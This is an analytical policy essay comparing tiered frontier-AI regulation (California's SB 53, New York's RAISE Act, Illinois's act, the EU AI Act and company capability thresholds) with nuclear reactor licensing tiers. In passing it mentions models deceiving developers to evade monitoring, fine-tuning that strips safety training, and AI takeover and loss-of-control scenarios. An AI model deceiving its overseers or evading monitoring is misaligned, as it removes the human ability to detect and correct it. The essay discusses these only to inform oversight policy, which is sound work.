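|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report with each new model | no | yes | yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | no | yes | yes |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | no | yes | yes |
| Published safety framework, which the developer must follow | no | no | yes (Illinois from 2028) |
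| Published summaries of risk assessments | no | no | yes |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | no | no | yes |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | no | no | New York and Illinois |
| Annual independent audit | no | no | Illinois, from 2028 |

The basic report contains little about safety. It gives the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, and its intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part.

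The revenue test protects small companies, but it can put a powerful model in the lighter class. Suppose a new company raises $10 billion and trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before it has sold anything. It would have to publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but it would not need a safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. An established company with $50 billion in revenue and a model at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have no duties under the three laws, although the EU would presume that its model poses systemic risk.

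California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may also become dangerous, and that the state may then need another law. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training which class they will be in, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

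Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If people are in imminent danger, the California and Illinois laws require a report to the relevant authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy, counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers can therefore leave many near misses unreported.

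### Capability thresholds in company policies

SB 53 and its counterparts require large developers to define which capabilities could make a model catastrophic, but let the companies choose the thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such thresholds. All three revise their policies often, but the 2025 versions show how sorting models by capability works.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
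|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers tested | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control |
| Who decides | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | the company's governance bodies |
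| What follows | stricter standards for release and for security | safeguards before release, and at the highest level during development too | stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release |

Anthropic used compute to decide when to test a model, and the capabilities it found in testing to decide what to do next. It required a full assessment when a new model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which it defined as an improvement equal to at least a fourfold increase in compute. It also required an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model.

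The tests include expert question sets, attempts by specialists to get dangerous help, and uplift trials. In an uplift trial, one group attempts part of a dangerous task with the model and another attempts it with only ordinary resources such as the internet. The difference between their scores shows how much the model helps. The company then has to judge whether a higher test score means that someone could build a real weapon with the model's help.

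In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its next level of safeguards. It had not established that the model crossed its weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, people using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a plan to acquire a biological weapon as people with only the internet. The safeguards included software that blocks dangerous answers as the model writes them and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, the same day under its ordinary standard.

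OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" capability in cybersecurity although it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a complete attack. The company added monitoring and limited some advanced functions to users it had vetted. Both companies chose stricter safeguards when they were unsure of a model's capability, which is how a cautious threshold should work. But each company also wrote its own threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and judged the result.

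A company can also rewrite its policy. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to stop training or withhold a model if it could not provide the required safeguards. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

A company can also delay a model for reasons other than crossing a threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company said no incident had prompted the decision (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

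### Publishing, auditing and asking permission

Under SB 53, a developer must follow the framework it publishes. But the law sets no minimum for the thresholds or safeguards, so a company can comply more easily by promising little. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls this "a very light-touch approach" and contrasts it with a broader bill that the governor had vetoed. A company must still publish its reasons within 30 days when it materially changes its framework, so the public can at least see if it weakens its commitments.

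An audit checks whether the company has kept its promises. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required one every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the final version, signed in March 2026, does not. Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

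The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have no financial interest in the developer, have access to unredacted documents and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor tests compliance with the Act, including the developer's own framework, but does not decide whether the model is safe, so a developer with weak thresholds could pass. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to need an audit, $3 million is at most 0.6 per cent of annual revenue.

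Illinois's filing requirement looks more like a licence because, from January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state does not review the model before accepting it. New York has a similar requirement, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*).

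None of the four laws requires a developer to prove to a regulator that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. The EU comes closest. Providers in its upper tier must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but they do not have to wait for approval before release. The AI Act does require a conformity assessment before sale for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, but this requirement depends on the use rather than the model's power and does not apply yet.

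China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The assessment mostly concerns prohibited content, and the rules don't use a compute threshold to decide which models need one.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

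### Amodei's proposal for frontier developers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in November 2026 for a law that would go much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause and outlines five elements for legislation:

- **Risk assessment:** Companies would assess each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
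- **Testing:** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside experts would have roughly the same access as employees, to check how the company manages risk.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successors.
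- **Pacing the frontier:** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second element would give the government power to block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret. The existing laws require most of their public reporting when a developer releases a model. Amodei's plan would start earlier, because a model can be stolen or get out of control before anyone outside the company uses it.

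Amodei had earlier considered pacing the industry by limiting the compute that companies use for research into new capabilities. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds run by a qualified agency. A model that reached a threshold could go ahead only with matching safety and security measures. This would reward companies for improving their safeguards, whereas a compute limit would slow careful and careless developers equally. The government, rather than the company, would also decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

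Parekh describes the combination as close to "a license to train". That is a fair description of the government's power, but it does not settle who bears the burden of proof. In writing the law, Congress would have to choose between letting the government stop a model that presents an unacceptable risk and making every model wait until its developer has shown that it is safe. A regulator short of staff or evidence might let a dangerous model through by default under the first rule, while the same shortage would delay the model under the second.

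Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan. After training a model, it waits 14 days before letting that model do research to improve later models, and it has started working with embedded evaluators. Amodei argues that voluntary steps are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could put the public at risk.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which the industry would raise only as safeguards proved effective. According to Parekh, they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. Amodei's ideas, however, met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but a bill would need President Trump's signature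 or enough votes to override a veto.

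## Where the comparison between reactor tiers and AI tiers holds and fails

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked OpenAI's Sam Altman whether AI tools should need licences too. Altman agreed, and said the company would be "enthusiastic" about a new agency to oversee them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Two years later he told senators that the industry should "keep doing the things that have worked for so long", testimony that Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his first.

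The history of reactor tiers is more relevant to how a regulator can require less of some developers without letting a dangerous project through than to Graham's question of whether to license AI at all.

### For and against nuclear-style licensing

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the themes concern the early atomic age, rivalry between states and international control. A newer, fairly optimistic group deals with domestic safety regulation. These works propose that developers show in advance that risks stay below set levels, and that a regulator have enough expertise to check. Hatz accepts that AI differs from nuclear technology in important ways. It is software, it changes quickly, private companies dominate it, and people disagree about its risks. But Hatz argues that finding out why a nuclear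 policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

Supporters of licensing usually want it only for the most dangerous projects. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points to licensing in power generation, aviation and drug manufacture, and would license AI activities only where they could cause large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. It considers licences for developing a model as well as for releasing it, because someone could steal the model before release. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. It compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of the AI disaster are less clear.

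*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) compares test reactors to AI models that companies use internally before they sell them. A test reactor needs a construction permit, an operating licence and a safety analysis even though it is not a commercial product, and the paper concludes that American rules treat it in "largely the same way" as a power reactor. The paper is right about the steps but overstates how similar the work is. A research reactor owner can often base the safety analysis on one assumed accident and do without emergency cooling. The paper's main point still holds, because being only for research does not exempt a reactor from licensing, whereas an AI company in the United States can use a new model internally without anyone's permission.

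Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, supports applying nuclear regulators' methods to AI but opposes a general licence for models above some level of capability. Nuclear regulators examine every component, down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into a catastrophe. Khlaaf argues that AI companies should therefore apply the same rigour to the harm their products already do, such as discrimination. Khlaaf opposes the licence because AI consists of ordinary software and hardware, so licensing it would either cover much of the rest of computing or restrict access to the building blocks to a privileged few.

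Other critics object to a different nuclear precedent, non-proliferation, which would confine advanced AI models to a few licensed companies. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that this benefits only the incumbents. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that a nuclear framework distracts from practical rules for each sector. Both object to treating AI like bomb material, whereas reactor licensing is meant to make the owner prove that the plant is safe, and the NRC will license anyone who can. The worry about incumbents still applies if only large companies can afford the proof.

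### Fuel mass and training compute as proxies

The proposed Part 57 limits a reactor to 10 tonnes of heavy metal, and AI laws set their thresholds at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Both quantities are proxies for a hazard that is much harder to measure.

| | Heavy metal in the core | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows it | at the design stage | before training starts |
| How an outsider could check it | fuel records and inspection | records of the computing provider |
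| What it tracks best | long-lived fission products | cost and, roughly, general ability |
| What it misses | power, cooling, form of the fuel | quality of the data, later improvements, tools, number of users |
| Whether the relationship changes | very little | yes, as methods improve |

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using compute to set thresholds. A developer can calculate it easily before training, a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model's design, and a developer who cuts it will usually get a weaker model. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. They still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because more compute only tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors only tend to mean more ability, and more ability only tends to mean more risk.

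Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold only as an "initial filter". A company that crossed it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler add that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final duties, a principle that would serve nuclear regulators equally well.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that training compute reliably indicates a model's capability. With better data and training methods, small models have outperformed much larger ones. On a public leaderboard, Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

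The two models differed less in compute than in size. The small one was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and the large one on about 3.5 trillion. By the formula given earlier, the small model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and the large one about 4 × 10²⁴, a roughly fivefold gap, compared with a more than twentyfold gap in size. Hooker's example still shows that a model can outperform one trained with five times the compute. But both models were well below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the example does not show that a threshold would have missed the most capable models of the day. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* counters that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

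Hooker also complains that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The NRC admitted much the same about its old 10 MW line, but it did publish a comparison of reactors to support the 10-tonne limit. Proposals for international AI agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight and finds that only four set figures. Their thresholds for prohibiting training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and their thresholds for requiring licensing or monitoring range from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP.

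Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine several measures into a risk index. The index is a good idea if regulators can agree on what goes into it. The percentile would keep up with the technology, but it would always cover the same share of models, however dangerous they were. A nuclear regulator who did this would apply strict rules to the largest tenth of reactors each year, regardless of how much radioactive material they could release.

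The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Heim and Koessler also want other measures alongside compute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers fall into three camps. Some support compute thresholds if governments design them well, some would avoid them, and some would use them only with measures more closely tied to risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) belongs to the third camp. It warns that compute is a poor indicator of how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it, which limits how well it can predict risk.

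### Why a compute threshold ages faster than a fuel limit

Physics limits how much energy uranium can yield. Splitting every atom in 10 tonnes of heavy metal would release enough energy to run a 3,000 MW reactor for about nine years, and no invention can raise that limit. Engineers may get closer to it with fuels that last longer, but the energy a reactor can extract from 10 tonnes changes slowly.

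The abilities a model gains from 10²⁶ FLOP of training depend on the methods used to train it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. A threshold of 10²⁶ would still cover the newest and most expensive models, but developers could reproduce the previous year's most dangerous ability while staying below it.

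Several other techniques add ability that training compute reflects only partly or not at all. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) groups the recent ones into three kinds: using more compute when the model answers, connecting it to tools and memory so that it can act as an agent, and compressing its abilities into small models that run on consumer hardware. Ansari suggests that a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might, with heavy computing at the time of use, reach abilities that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training. The factor of 100 is an illustration drawn from a review of other people's research, not a measurement.

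The general point is plausible because extra attempts take little compute. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write an answer of 10,000 tokens. If it solves a hard problem once in 100 tries, 300 independent tries give it a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Together, the 300 tries use less than a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when a computer can test it, as with a software exploit, and much harder with a recipe for a pathogen.

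In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens of training text, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in all would take another 5 × 10²³. Under the preamble to the EU's law, both count toward the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but together they reach only about an eighth of it. This total excludes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that such a student could fall below the EU's threshold, though the European Commission can still classify it using benchmarks and other evidence. The American state laws don't give regulators this power.

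Further training after the main run can also improve a model's performance. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements are equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute, so a model that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one that used between 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶. They nevertheless recommended counting only the main run, because later stages typically used about 1 per cent as much compute and downstream developers repeat them constantly. That advice is outdated now that developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and the state laws sensibly count that compute.

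The comparison is also weak on verification. Nuclear operators keep their own records, but an inspector can visit the site and count the fuel elements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that AI regulators in the three jurisdictions it studied rely on figures reported by developers and have no independent technical means of checking them. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes training spread across many sites as a growing problem.

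A compute threshold is good at identifying models with new abilities, but poor at identifying models trained with much less compute that can do what earlier models did two years ago. It is therefore much more useful to a regulator who mainly wants early warning than to one who wants to keep a particular ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, out of general circulation.

### The missing dose limit

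In addition to considering fuel mass, the NRC would require a Part 57 applicant to assume a severe accident and show that nobody outside the site would receive more than 1 rem. Under an equivalent AI rule, a developer would assume that its safeguards had failed and show that the harm would stay below a stated level. California's definition of catastrophic risk supplies a possible level, but the calculation of harm is missing.

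In a dose calculation, each step after the core accounts for radioactive material being held back or diluted. An analyst who doubts a barrier can assume it fails completely and still calculate a finite dose. Even after the power surge at SL-1, a neighbour a few hundred metres away would have received less than 1 rem, by the earlier estimate.

With an AI model, the later steps can add to the hazard. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples, can remove its safety training or teach it a new skill. Someone can also connect it to a web browser, a laboratory's ordering system or a bank account. Copying the model is even easier. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer in a little over three hours. Building a second microreactor takes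 a factory and tonnes of enriched uranium. A developer that has published its weights cannot count the copies, whereas the NRC will know how many reactors are in a fleet when it adds up their risks.

The harm also depends on things outside the model. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the number of deaths would depend on how the disease spread and how well hospitals coped, and no property of the model would limit it. Carpenter (2024) studied whether the approval system for drugs would suit frontier AI and lists three reasons for doubt: harm may spread in this way, the product is hard to define, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm.

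A model produces text and computer commands, but most physical harm also requires people, materials and equipment, many of which governments already control. A would-be poisoner with perfect instructions, for example, still has to buy the chemicals. These barriers give reason to think that many models would do little harm in practice. They do not set an upper limit on that harm, however, because they vary with the danger and are weakest for attacks carried out entirely on computers.

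If a weak model does no better on any dangerous task than one that anybody has been able to download for two years, its developer can at least argue that it adds little to what criminals already have. Small developers could make this argument cheaply, and it rests on experience as well as testing. The argument fails for a small model trained on specialised data, such as virus genomes. That model may be poor at conversation and still better than any public model at the one task that matters.

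### How far tests, safety cases and release limits can help

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments available to AI developers into four kinds, three of which have fairly close counterparts in reactor licensing.

| Argument | What the AI developer claims | Nearest reactor equivalent |
|---|---|---|
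| Inability | the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it or its users tried | the whole inventory could escape without exceeding the dose limit |
| Control | safeguards around the model would prevent the harm | the building and filters would contain the release |
| Trustworthiness | the model could do harm but would behave as intended | the core's natural feedback keeps its power in check |
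| Deference | a trustworthy AI adviser judges the model to be safe | none |

Inability is the only safety argument that resembles a maximum hypothetical accident, because it does not depend on any safeguard working. The evidence for it comes from capability tests. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute thresholds for this reason, arguing that evaluations cannot account for every potential risk.

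If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 1,000 independent attempts, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below about three in 1,000. An attacker who made another 1,000 attempts could still succeed up to about three times on average. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by measuring how often the model completes easier steps towards the task, much as nuclear engineers test components when they cannot wait 3,000 years for a rare fault. They should also test the model as a thief would use it, with its safety training removed and the best available tools attached. The result would be the closest AI equivalent to a reactor's unmitigated dose. Heim and Koessler recommend fine-tuning and similar enhancement before a full evaluation.

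Arguments that AI models can be controlled depend on limiting their release. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, block some answers, restrict some functions to vetted users, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can also cap the number of copies, which does much to restore the missing bound. These measures work only while the weights stay secret. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing models in use and finds that commercial technology already supports 15, but that none is adequate against a determined government running the model itself. Fine-tuning defeats the protections built into the model, though those on the company's platform can survive.

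A safety argument for a weak model can therefore partly follow the hypothetical-accident approach, but one for a strong model needs something like a maximum credible accident, with separate evidence for every claim about a safeguard. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would require a safety case at each predetermined threshold, but says that developers cannot yet write complete safety cases for models much more advanced than today's.

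Nuclear licensing is less exact than some advocates suggest. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says reactor designs "must show" fewer than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years, and *Taking control* (2023) says developers have to meet a 0.1 per cent limit on cancer risk. The NRC treats both figures as goals, not licensing limits. The cancer goal is that a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of fatal cancer that its neighbours already face from other causes. American regulators have always relied on judgement as well as numbers, so the lack of an agreed number for AI is not by itself a reason to give up on safety cases. However, reactor engineers can base their judgement on decades of measurements.

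### Who has to show that a model belongs in the light tier

A reactor's owner must show that the reactor qualifies for lighter treatment. If a Part 57 applicant cannot do so, the heavier rules apply. Even the five-watt reactor in Idaho has a licence, so the NRC knows that it exists and can inspect it.

A compute threshold works the other way round. A developer below 10²⁶ FLOP has no obligations under the three American state laws and does not have to explain why it is exempt. If it has miscounted its compute, or if its small model has an unexpected ability, officials are unlikely to find out before harm occurs. Brookings similarly criticised Altman's 2023 proposal, calling a licence that applied only above a certain scale of capabilities especially insufficient.

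The EU's upper tier is closer to the nuclear pattern, because a developer whose model is above the threshold must rebut the presumption of systemic risk to leave the tier. For models below the threshold, the burden is on the Commission, which can move a model up only if it notices it.

Company policies based on capability have drawn the same complaint. *Taking control* argues that they reverse the burden of proof, because a company may keep scaling up until its tests detect danger. It proposes prohibiting development above a compute threshold unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) holds that such evidence must show that the developer understands how the system works and has adequate safeguards, not just that there are no clear signs of danger. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous ability.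 This shows that a capability policy can favour caution, but the company was free to write a less cautious one.

One argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in an International Court of Justice case about French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the party causing a threat may hold most of the evidence about it. The argument is strong for a company with a secret model and thousands of internal test results, but weaker for a small team that has adapted a public model and knows little more about it than an outside expert.

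A regulator also needs enough staff to check the safety claims it receives. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make developers responsible for demonstrating safety, and says governments will have to build the capacity to evaluate their claims. The NRC's few research reactor inspectors missed the warning signs at NIST. An AI regulator that demanded a safety case for every small model would soon have far more documents than its staff could read.

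A short declaration could cover part of the gap. Developers within a factor of ten below the threshold could report how much compute they used, whether they trained on a larger model's output, and how the model scored on a few standard tests of dangerous ability. The regulator could ask for more if an answer looked worrying. This would take little work, much as the operator of a 100-watt critical assembly may need only one pessimistic calculation. Developers further below the threshold would file nothing. Specialised models, such as those trained on viral genomes, would need a separate trigger based on their training data.

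### What sceptics and proponents can each take from reactors

Skeptics of catastrophic AI risk can point out that nuclear rules address a hazard everyone accepts. Physicists could calculate what a reactor contained before anyone built a large one. Khlaaf makes this contrast and finds no scientific basis for predictions of extinction by AI. An essay in Law & Liberty argues that the dangers of new AI are speculative, so an agency that licensed only projects already shown to be safe would turn the precautionary principle into bureaucracy and ignore the benefits it prevented. The Spectator Australia compares a single AI regulator to a hypothetical Department of Electricity, founded in 1900 to write one code for everything from toasters to aeroplanes, and says that task would have been too complex to succeed.

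Sceptics can also cite evidence on nuclear costs. Nordhaus argues that the main expense of regulation is in building the reactors, not in the paperwork. The EPR, a large European design, has two containment systems and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs roughly twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. If Nordhaus is right, lighter paperwork will do little for a small developer that still has to build safeguards meant for a large one.

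Fixed costs fall hardest on small AI companies. Using 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run at about $70 million and of a 10²⁵ run at about $7 million. A thorough safety assessment costing $1 million would add 1.4 per cent to the first and 14 per cent to the second, and would exceed the entire computing cost of a 10²⁴ run. If the price of computing keeps halving every 2.1 years, the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a 10²⁶ run will cost $7 million after seven years, and a threshold meant for the largest companies will apply to much smaller ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours regulation at 10²⁶ FLOP and supports oversight in proportion to risk so that it does not slow low-risk training.

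Proponents of strict rules can cite the same history. The NRC grants lighter treatment because it can put an upper bound on the possible harm, and where nobody can do that, nuclear practice offers no precedent for an exemption. Regulators usually demand wider margins and more tests when they are uncertain about a new reactor design. ControlAI, a campaign group, applies this reasoning in a plan for three kinds of licence. The first would cover training above 10²⁵ FLOP and require applicants to present detailed plans for reducing risk and shutting systems down.

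Much of the disagreement is about what a regulator should do when it cannot calculate the worst case. The sceptics' argument is strongest for small developers whose models have no abilities that public models lack, because strict duties would cost them a lot and prevent little harm. It is weakest for the few companies at the frontier, because they can afford the assessment, they hold the evidence, and their own tests have already failed to rule out dangerous abilities.

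Both sides should be careful about which nuclear rules they cite, because those rules are changing. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that governments are lowering long-established safety thresholds to build plants faster, and they link this to AI's demand for electricity. A threshold that a regulator relaxed to meet a construction deadline is a poor model for AI law.
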